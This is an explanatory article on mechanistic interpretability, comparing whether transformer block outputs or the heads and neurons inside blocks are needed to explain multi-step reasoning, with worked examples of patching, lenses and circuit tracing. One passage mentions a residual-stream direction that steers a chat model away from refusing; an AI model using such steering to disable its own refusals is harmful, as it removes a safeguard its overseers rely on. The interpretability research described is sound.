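# Which model internals are needed to explain multi-step reasoning in transformer language models

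## Where a transformer's computation can be measured, and what counts as enough

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of near-identical layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. Anyone with the model's weights can record every number computed during a forward pass, and can also overwrite some of those numbers and let the run continue. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses these recordings and changes to work out how a model produces its output.

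Even a fairly small model produces hundreds of thousands of numbers per token, and researchers disagree about which of them an explanation of the model's reasoning must include. Some think the vectors passed from one layer to the next are enough. Others want to trace the components inside each layer, and still others argue that attention patterns (the weights with which one token position reads from others) need a separate explanation.

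The disagreement matters most for multi-step reasoning, where researchers are trying to find the intermediate steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, defines multi-step reasoning as drawing conclusions through a sequence of intermediate steps, each building on the one before. A model can carry out these steps silently or in writing.

In the silent form, for example, a model can complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" immediately. The answer rests on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call such an unstated middle term a bridge entity. We cannot tell from the correct answer alone whether the model used the bridge entity inside a single forward pass or relied on a direct association between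 Dallas and Austin learned in training. Pan and colleagues collect evidence that models often take shortcuts of this second kind.

A model can write out its reasoning when it solves a word problem. Suppose a box holds 12 pens, and Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens. When asked how many pens are left, the model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31" before it answers. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Each token comes from its own forward pass, and later passes can use the 36 because it is part of their input. An explanation of the 31 therefore has to cover several passes and the text that connects them.

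### One block, step by step

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. The layers, or blocks, then add to it one after another. Each block consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. If x is the vector that enters a block, two additions produce the vector y that leaves it:

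```
x′ = x + attention(x)
y  = x′ + MLP(x′)
```

The block outputs the vector y, which becomes the next block's x. Only the attention sublayer moves information between positions. What it adds at one position depends on the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The MLP sublayer processes each position separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls these equations from the bottom of the stack upward. The block output at any depth then equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP sublayers have added so far. A sublayer can't erase the stream, but it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

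The equations omit a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each sublayer. Barez and colleagues also omit it, reasoning that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring weights. This simplification works for analysing a finished run, but it is less exact for interventions, because changing the vector also changes the scaling factor.

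An attention sublayer contains several heads that run in parallel. For one head, at position i, and for each position j up to and including i:

```
score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d
a(i, j)     = softmax over j of score(i, j)
head(i)     = sum over j of a(i, j) × (x_j W_V W_O)
```

Here d is the number of dimensions the head works in. The product x_i W_Q is the query and x_j W_K is the key. The score is higher when the two are more closely aligned. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights, which sum to one, are the head's attention pattern at position i. The head then uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors x_j W_V, and the matrix W_O maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The sum of all the heads' outputs is the sublayer's contribution.

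*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) groups the four matrices into two pairs, a rearrangement it credits to Kobayashi and colleagues and to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. Knowing one circuit is not enough to work out the other.

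Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the split between the QK and OV circuits with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the QK circuit of an induction head puts a high weight on "Sally", and the OV circuit adds information about "Sally" to the stream, which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the query from "Aunt" matches the position of "Sally" because a head in an earlier block has already copied information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Sally" therefore contains information about the "Aunt" before it, which the QK circuit matches. Even in this two-head mechanism, a plot of the induction head's attention pattern alone would not reveal its cause in the earlier block.

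The MLP sublayer multiplies x′ by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The nonlinear function's outputs are the MLP activations, one per neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's contribution is the sum of those vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. The Llama 3 models use a gated variant with an extra multiplication before that sum. Barez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that attention moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

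Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or a learned dictionary unit, that represents a recognisable property such as "Texas". The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no inherent meaning, and a feature can lie along any direction.

### Three questions behind one vocabulary

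Papers use the same words for different places in a transformer. "Hidden state" usually means a block's output, as in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which converts the hidden state at each intermediate layer into a prediction. In this context, "intermediate layers" means the outputs of blocks before the last one, though a newcomer could easily think it means the heads and neurons inside a block. Barez and colleagues use "hidden" for the residual stream in some passages and for MLP neurons in others.

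"Block output" is also ambiguous. Ferrando and colleagues use "attention block output" for the sum of the heads before the model adds it to the residual stream. That sum is part of the block update, y − x, not the running total, y. Papers also count layers and neurons differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, as having 33 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 32 layers. The 33rd is presumably the embedding, and the 4,096 "neurons" are the coordinates of the residual stream. In the stricter sense of "neuron", each MLP in that model has 14,336.

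An explanation of multi-step reasoning might need only the final block output, the outputs of all the blocks, or also the heads and neurons inside the blocks. If an experimenter finds "Texas" in the "hidden states of intermediate layers", that counts against relying on the final block output alone. It doesn't show whether the explanation also needs the heads and neurons inside the blocks.

### How many numbers each site yields

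Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 blocks, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, 32 attention heads per block and 14,336 neurons per MLP, according to Meta's paper. Each head works in 128 dimensions (4,096 divided by 32). To save memory, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, so a block has only 8 sets.

| Site | Calculation | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Final block output | 4,096 | 4,096 |
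| All block outputs | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Queries, keys and values | 32 × (32 + 8 + 8) × 128 | 196,608 |
| Attention and MLP contributions, kept apart | 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| MLP activations | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Attention weights of the token at position t | 32 × 32 × t | 1,024 × t |

Only the last row depends on the length of the text. The model has 1,024 heads, and each assigns one weight to every position up to the current one. At the 128th token, there are exactly as many attention weights as numbers in all the block outputs. From the 449th token on, the attention weights also outnumber the MLP activations. *Efficient allocation of image recognition and LLM tasks on multi-GPU system* (2025) gives the model's context length as 8,192 tokens, and the last token of a full context has about 8.4 million attention weights. Over the full context, there are about 34 billion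 attention weights and about 1.07 billion numbers in the block outputs. The successor, Llama 3.1 8B, has the same number of blocks and heads but accepts 131,072 positions, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so the last token of its full context has about 134 million attention weights.

These counts don't measure amounts of information, because the values inside a block are a function of what enters it. Given the model's weights and one block's outputs at every position in the text, one can in principle compute the next block's queries, keys, attention patterns and MLP activations with a few matrix multiplications. Recording those values as well adds no information.

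Measurements inside a block show what each attention head and the MLP contribute to its output. The difference between consecutive block outputs, the block update, is a single vector that is the sum of 32 head contributions and one MLP contribution. Infinitely many combinations of 33 vectors give the same sum, so finding the actual contributions requires recomputing them with the weights, which already means examining the inside of the block.

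### The measuring tools

Most of the evidence on multi-step reasoning comes from a few methods. Probes and the logit lens only read activations, while activation patching, ablation and attention knockout change the model's computation and so can test what causes its output.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict some property. For the Dallas prompt, one could collect block outputs at the city's name over a few hundred prompts about different American cities, label each with the correct state, fit a linear classifier and test it on cities it has not seen. High accuracy on those cities would show that the outputs at that site contain the state in a form a simple function can extract, but not that any later block uses it. Low accuracy is even weaker evidence, since the probe may be too simple for the way the model encodes the property. Barez and colleagues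 recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate block's output by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining blocks. It needs no training and scores the whole vocabulary at once. If "Texas" ranks near the top halfway through the model and "Austin" overtakes it in later blocks, this suggests that the model reaches "Austin" through an intermediate state that the output layer would decode as "Texas".

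However, the logit lens assumes that intermediate blocks use the same format as the last one. This assumption fails for some models, and the tuned lens paper reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of openly released models. The tuned lens instead learns a correction for each layer, using the model's final prediction as the training target. Barez and colleagues argue that this makes it less useful for studying intermediate steps, because a lens trained to match the final answer tends to skip over what came before it. Either lens can recover a word from an activation even if the model doesn't use that information, and can miss a word that is stored in another format.

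Activation patching carries an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs. The first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but swaps in one saved activation from the clean run. If the third run gives "Paris" where the second did not, that activation matters for the answer. To put a number on it, they take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" and compute

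```
effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

A positive result shows that the activation carries a difference between these two prompts that can change the output. It doesn't show how the model computed that difference or whether other routes lead to the same answer. Some positive results are also guaranteed. For example, patching the final block output at the last position always restores "Paris", because only the unembedding remains.

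Whether a fact appears to be processed at a particular layer depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they added random noise to the subject's embedding, the measured effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, the peak largely disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend replacing the subject instead.

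Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on small attention-only models in which removing the induction heads damages the model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. Such a result shows that the behaviour depends on the component, but not what the component computes. The size of the damage can also be misleading, because zero may itself be an abnormal input for later blocks. Null results are harder to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one, so a head can take part in every normal run and still seem dispensable when removed.

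Attention knockout is a narrower intervention that stops selected heads, or all heads in a range of blocks, from attending from one position to another. The experimenter sets the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero and scales up the rest to sum to one. In the Dallas prompt, one could prevent the last position from attending to "Dallas" in blocks 10 to 20. If the probability of "Austin" then falls sharply, the direct route between the two positions matters in those blocks. The test does not show whether that route carried information about "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin". If the probability does not change, the information may have reached the last position in an earlier block or passed through a token in between.

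### Three senses of "enough"

A set of measurements determines the output if someone with the model's weights could compute the output from those measurements alone. The final block output at the last position is enough, since one multiplication turns it into the logits. The block outputs at any single depth are also enough if they cover every position, because the rest of the forward pass depends only on them. A block output from halfway up the model at a single position generally isn't enough, because later attention heads also use the other positions. The prompt, together with the weights, also determines the output probabilities, but it doesn't explain how the model reasoned. Showing that measurements determine the output therefore doesn't establish what steps the model took to reach it.

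A site can also be enough for control, meaning that an experimenter can steer the output by making changes there. In the standard example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that steers a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way, or the complete way, in which the model represents it. An experimenter can also use the direction to steer the model without knowing how the model computes the direction's usual value.

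The third sense of "enough" is "enough to explain." For multi-step reasoning, a sensible standard is that an explanation names the steps and predicts the results of interventions nobody has tried yet. If it didn't have to name the steps, a copy of the model would count as a perfect explanation of itself, since running the copy predicts the result of every intervention. Prediction is required because otherwise any simple account that fits the existing data would qualify.

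Explaining a behaviour means saying what the parts of the model behind it compute and correctly predicting a new case, which is a stricter standard than most of the scores in use. Researchers often summarise a behaviour as a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim produces it. They call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a corrupted run. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Even a sufficient circuit only reproduces the behaviour, and does not by itself show what its parts compute.

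Suppose the claim in the Dallas example is that the block outputs at "Dallas" represent Texas by block 12, heads in blocks 15 to 18 copy this to the last position, and later MLPs turn "capital" and "Texas" into "Austin". (The block numbers are invented.) This claim implies results that detecting "Texas" with a probe would not. Replacing the Texas feature with a California feature at block 12 should yield "Sacramento". Blocking attention to "Dallas" in blocks 15 to 18 should prevent the correct answer, but blocking it after block 18 should change almost nothing. If the swap works but the blocking results don't match these predictions, the claim is right about the bridge entity but wrong about how the information reaches the last position.

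## The case that block outputs are enough

A standard transformer carries nothing from one block to the next except the residual stream. Researchers who think block outputs are enough to explain multi-step reasoning can build on this fact. Their argument goes like this:

1. Each block computes its outputs only from the previous block's outputs and its own fixed weights.
2. So the block outputs at all positions of one layer fix the rest of the forward pass, including the probabilities for the next token.
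3. So anything the model has worked out by that layer, and will still use, must be in those outputs in some form.
4. Explaining multi-step reasoning means saying what the intermediate results are and in what order they arise, so the block outputs of all layers are enough for an explanation.

Let h(l) be the full set of block outputs at layer l, with one vector per position. Then

```
h(l+1) = F(h(l))
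```

where F is the next block, weights included. Every block has its own F.

An intermediate result can affect the computation after layer l only if it makes some difference to h(l). Suppose two prompts of the same length have identical block outputs at layer 12 at every position. From there on, both runs do the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so they end with the same probabilities. If block 9 computed "Texas" in only one of the runs, that difference has vanished by layer 12 and can't affect the answer.

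The claim that block outputs contain all the information is close to a mathematical fact about the architecture, and I know of no serious dispute over it. People disagree about whether this makes block outputs enough for an explanation.

The argument depends on having the block outputs at every position, because a later head may still have to copy "Texas" from the token "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a state that evolves from layer to layer. They recorded it before every attention and MLP sublayer on 1,000 text samples, and found that a coordinate's value at one point correlates strongly with its value at the next (above 0.8 even in early layers). But they recorded it only at the last token, so their vectors are not the full state in the equation.

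The phrase "the rest of the forward pass" also limits the claim. When the model processes a newly chosen token, block 5 at that position attends to block 4's outputs at earlier positions. The new token and the outputs of all layers therefore determine what the model writes next, but the outputs of layer 12 alone do not. The first premise also fails for some newer architectures, in which later layers can select from earlier block outputs.

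### One direction for reasoning and recall

None of this shows that researchers can find anything useful in the vectors. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for a difference between questions that need reasoning and questions that need recall. It used four openly released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

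Their reasoning questions included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its multilingual counterpart MGSM. Their memory questions included PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They split a further benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by having GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). They then read the block output at the last token of each question and took a difference of means:

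```
r(l) = average output at layer l over reasoning questions
       − average output at layer l over memory questions
```

The direction r(l) separates the two kinds of question across subjects, languages and answer formats. On MMLU-Pro, questions whose vectors lay further along r(l) tended to have higher reasoning scores from GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

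Hong and colleagues tested whether the direction affects accuracy by adding a multiple of it to the block outputs of every question token at one layer. They pushed the outputs towards reasoning on the reasoning datasets and towards memory on the others, and tuned the multiple on separate validation questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and did not change in the other two. The median gain was 2.2 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained most, from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, while Mistral 7B rose only from 20.8 to 21.7 per cent on the same questions.

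They also tried GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K problems and generates 50 versions of each with changed numbers and other details. Pushing the vectors away from reasoning hurt accuracy more on these variants than on the original problems. The researchers suspect that the models had seen some of GSM8K in training and could rely on memory for the originals. A smaller test is less convincing. It used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose vectors lay on the "wrong" side of the boundary. Pushing the vectors to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent, but accuracy could only go up, and almost anything that changed the model's answers might have helped a little.

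These results support block outputs as a place to control reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence about its steps. In one of the test problems, written in German, Andy plants 90 geraniums and 40 fewer petunias, and the solver has to work out that there are 50 petunias and then that there are 140 flowers in total. The direction r(l) is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the 50. It is more like a setting than an intermediate result, and the experimenters chose it already knowing which datasets called for reasoning.

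### Swapping a concept that the model never writes

Much better evidence comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked on Anthropic's Claude models and did look for intermediate steps. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the question of how a small change to a block output would change the vectors at the top of the model, at the same position and at later ones. The answer for one prompt is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

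```
J_l     = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t
lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l · h ) )
```

Here t and t′ are token positions, W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the usual normalisation. If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging over many contexts isolates what an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, from its effect in one prompt. Each single-token word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer.

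For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each block output contained, then swapped the two amounts at every position and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

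They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time swapping the unstated middle term for a random one of the same kind. The model's answer changed to match the new middle term in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle term took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent. If swapping in "ant" changed the answer only because the "ant" direction contains some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth. The steps also appear in order in arithmetic. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reached the top of the lens first, 42 followed about 8 per cent of the model's depth later, and 49 came last.

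Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether their directions produce the effect themselves or are only close to directions that do. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a separate vector for each middle term by averaging block outputs over prompts that implied the term in different ways. They then split each vector into two parts: what they call the J-space component, which up to 25 lens directions could rebuild, and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

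| Part of the vector swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

So a small part of the block output accounted for most of the causal effect. The rest had little effect, most of which passed through the same directions in later layers.

This is the best support the position has by the standard set earlier, that an explanation should name the steps and predict the results of new interventions. The explanation names "spider" as a step and correctly predicts the answer 6 after the swap. However, three in ten swaps failed even on the larger models. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength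 of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The failures clustered where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

The lens misses some information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. The model must have tracked line length in both cases, and by the state argument, the information it still needed was somewhere in the block outputs, though the architecture doesn't guarantee that a given tool can find it there.

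Broader use of the lens directions also supports this case. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy fell to near zero on two-step questions but dropped only slightly on multiple-choice questions and on picking answers out of a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. Researchers at other laboratories have also read bridge entities from block outputs, and have patched block outputs to study how models track characters' beliefs.

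### Why the final block is a poor place to look

The discussion so far has used the outputs of many layers. The final block's output determines the next token but has almost no other use, because it is never an input to another block. This holds even as the model generates more tokens, since attention at each new position uses only the inputs to each block.

The state argument covers only the information the model will still use. Once the model has computed "Austin", it no longer has to keep "Texas", and later layers need fewer and fewer intermediate results. The embeddings also determine the output, but the model hasn't computed any intermediate results at that point, so the reasoning steps are in the layers between the embeddings and the top of the stack.

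Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers. In the last few layers it showed "edly" instead, the next piece of the word. Someone who saw only the final output at that token would have found evidence of the copying but not of the arithmetic. The researchers left the last block out when computing the lens for Sonnet because including it sometimes added noise.

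A swap at the final layer is no better evidence of reasoning, because it would change the answer even in a model that had memorised the number of legs on every animal and never represented a spider.

### One site per layer

Block outputs are also practical to use because every standard transformer has them, whatever it does inside its blocks. Models differ in how many heads they have, whether heads share keys, and how their MLPs work, so a method that depends on these details needs adjusting for each model. Hong and colleagues could apply the same subtraction to four model families, even though the coordinates of block outputs don't match between models.

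Block outputs also take far less storage than attention patterns on long texts, and reading them takes little computation. Once someone has computed the Jacobian lens for a model, applying it takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens averaged over as few as ten prompts already outperformed the logit lens. Block outputs are therefore the best place to start when first examining an unfamiliar behaviour.

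### Two attention patterns with the same result

A site can be a good place to start without being sufficient for an explanation. A toy example shows what a record of block outputs can leave undetermined. The prompt is "Ana's key is red. Ben's key is red. Ana's key is". At the last token, one attention head reads the two earlier colour words, and its value vectors encode only the colour: (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. For simplicity, the head ignores all other words and does nothing at other positions.

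Suppose two models, A and B, are identical except for this head's query and key weights. In model A the head attends to the colour that belongs to the person named last, and in model B it attends to the most recent colour. The scores for the first and second colour words are 4 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 4 in model B. Changing a colour doesn't affect these scores.

| | Attention to first / second colour | Head's output | Output after changing the first "red" to "blue" | Answer after the change |
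|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 / 0.02 | (1, 0) | (0.02, 0.98) | blue |
| Model B | 0.02 / 0.98 | (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.02) | red |

On the original prompt, the two models have the same block outputs at every layer and position, and both answer "red". But they give different answers after the same edit, and no one could have predicted this from the recorded vectors.

Anyone with the weights can recompute the attention pattern from the vectors that entered the block, but not from the vector that left it. If two value vectors are both (1, 0), for example, attention adds (1, 0) whether it weights them 0.98 and 0.02, the reverse, or any split in between.

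Defenders of block outputs can reply that the example does not affect their argument. An attention pattern is computed from block outputs, they would say, and contains no information beyond h(l) and F. Models A and B have different F's, and the argument included the weights from the start. Running each model's own F on the edited prompt gives the right answer.

That is correct about what determines the output, but critics can answer that the explanation now depends on F. The models differ only in W_Q and W_K, the QK circuit, so an explanation of why the edit matters has to include that circuit. If the defender only runs F without saying what it computes, the explanation is a copy of the model.

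A better reply from defenders is to patch the vector at the first "red" and see whether the answer changes. It does in model A but not in model B, so the test distinguishes the models without anyone looking at an attention pattern. But this shows only which word the model used in this prompt. Model A's head might be matching the owner's name, or it might always pick the first colour. Putting Ben's sentence first would show which it does. With enough such tests, a researcher could work out the head's rule from outside, and would then have a description of what the QK circuit does.

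A variant of the Jacobian lens gives this view some further support. Gurnee and colleagues recomputed the lens with attention patterns held fixed, ignoring any effect that changing a block output has on later attention patterns. The results were broadly similar, and the causal effects were sometimes larger. So for the concepts they studied, one can find useful directions without modelling changes in attention. However, the information still travels along the attention patterns the model computed, and holding those patterns fixed doesn't explain why the model computed them.

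*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a forum post that treats the residual stream as the model's working memory, is about right on what block outputs can and can't explain. Its experiment used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each block output as a combination of learned features. Removing these features one at a time and measuring the effect on the next layer revealed a chain of features for being inside parentheses. Removing that chain lowered the probability of a closing parenthesis on a new prompt from 42 per cent to almost zero, while removing a control chain of the same size lowered it by 3 percentage points. But keeping only the features in the chains ruined the output. According to the post, this approach shows what is computed and where, but not how the block that wrote each feature computed it.

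Gurnee and colleagues met the same limit. They list as open problems how concepts get into the J-space and how the model binds them together, since a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. To study how a concept moves between positions, they examined the OV circuits of individual heads and picked out the 1 per cent that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully. In a test where they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed, switching off those heads cut correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers caused no comparable drop.

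## The case for tracing the components inside each block

Gurnee and colleagues could read "spider" from a block output and swap it for "ant", but their lens didn't show how the model computed "spider" or how later blocks turned it into 8. Researchers who trace components think an explanation has to cover both steps. They argue that a block output contains what the model has computed so far, while an explanation must also name the components that computed it and the inputs they used.

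In the Dallas prompt, a model might reach "Austin" by first identifying Texas and through a memorised association at the same time. Swapping Texas for California can show that the Texas route matters. To find a second route and measure what each adds, a researcher has to separate contributions that the residual stream has already summed.

### From a computation graph to a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so every earlier component has an edge to it. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 blocks of 12 heads, has 156 heads and MLPs in total. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges between the model's nodes, treating each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

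A circuit is a small subset of these nodes and edges. The most common test task is indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to" with "Ana". The usual score, m, is the logit of "Ana" minus the logit of "Ben".

The direct way to find the circuit is to patch one edge at a time. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe how a method called ACDC automates this. It removes an edge, measures the effect on the task, and keeps the edge only if the effect exceeds a threshold. This takes a great many forward passes, so later methods estimate the effects from gradients:

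```
effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × ∂m/∂activation
```

If an activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and m rises by 0.8 per unit of activation, the estimated effect on m of patching in the corrupted value is −1.2. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every activation, but the estimate assumes that the derivative stays constant over the whole change. Other methods give each edge an on/off switch and train the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty for every edge left on.

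Researchers have also found circuits for multi-step reasoning. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) describes them in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The problems contain distracting clauses and take several steps to solve, which the models must do without writing out a chain of thought.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. It is complete if ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour, so that nothing important remains outside it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define both on one scale:

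```
faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))
completeness = (m(all but circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))
```

Here "nothing" means that every node in the graph takes its average value over a dataset. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest of the model. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good.

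A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. This is harder to establish than it sounds, as a four-unit network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates. Three hidden units feed one output:

```
v1 = max(0, x)     v2 = max(0, x)     v3 = x
output = v1 − v2 + v3
```

For inputs between 0 and 1, the network outputs x, and either v1 or v3 alone would give the same output. The network therefore has two minimal circuits with no unit in common. A search that tries removing one unit at a time misses both, because removing v1 or v3 changes the output to 0 and removing v2 changes it to 2x, so each unit looks indispensable.

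### How to build an attribution graph

Whole heads and MLPs are coarse units, because each does many unrelated jobs on different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trace features instead. At Anthropic they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

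```
a_l = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) · x_l )
ŷ_l = sum over k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) · a_k
```

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l holds the feature activations, and ŷ_l is the approximation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_l and the real output while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

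For a single prompt, the researchers turn these features into an attribution graph in five steps:

1. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold both fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. An error node at each layer and position holds whatever part of the MLP's output the features failed to reconstruct.
3. For each pair of active features, they compute how much the earlier one contributes to the later one's input.
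4. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. They group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for Texas.

Freezing attention and normalisation leaves only one nonlinear operation, the threshold inside each feature. The contributions therefore add up exactly:

```
edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight(s → t)
input to t  = sum of all edges into t
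```

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has an input of 5.0. The graph might divide this into 2.5 from Texas features, 1.5 from features for naming a capital, 0.6 from Dallas features and 0.4 from an error node (these numbers are invented). The block outputs don't contain this breakdown.

Before pruning, the rebuilt computation gives exactly the original model's output because the error nodes make up any difference by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The graph shows what attention heads copy between positions, but not why they attend to those positions.

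### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The paper's simplified graph has two main branches. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Both branches feed into a "say Austin" group and also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

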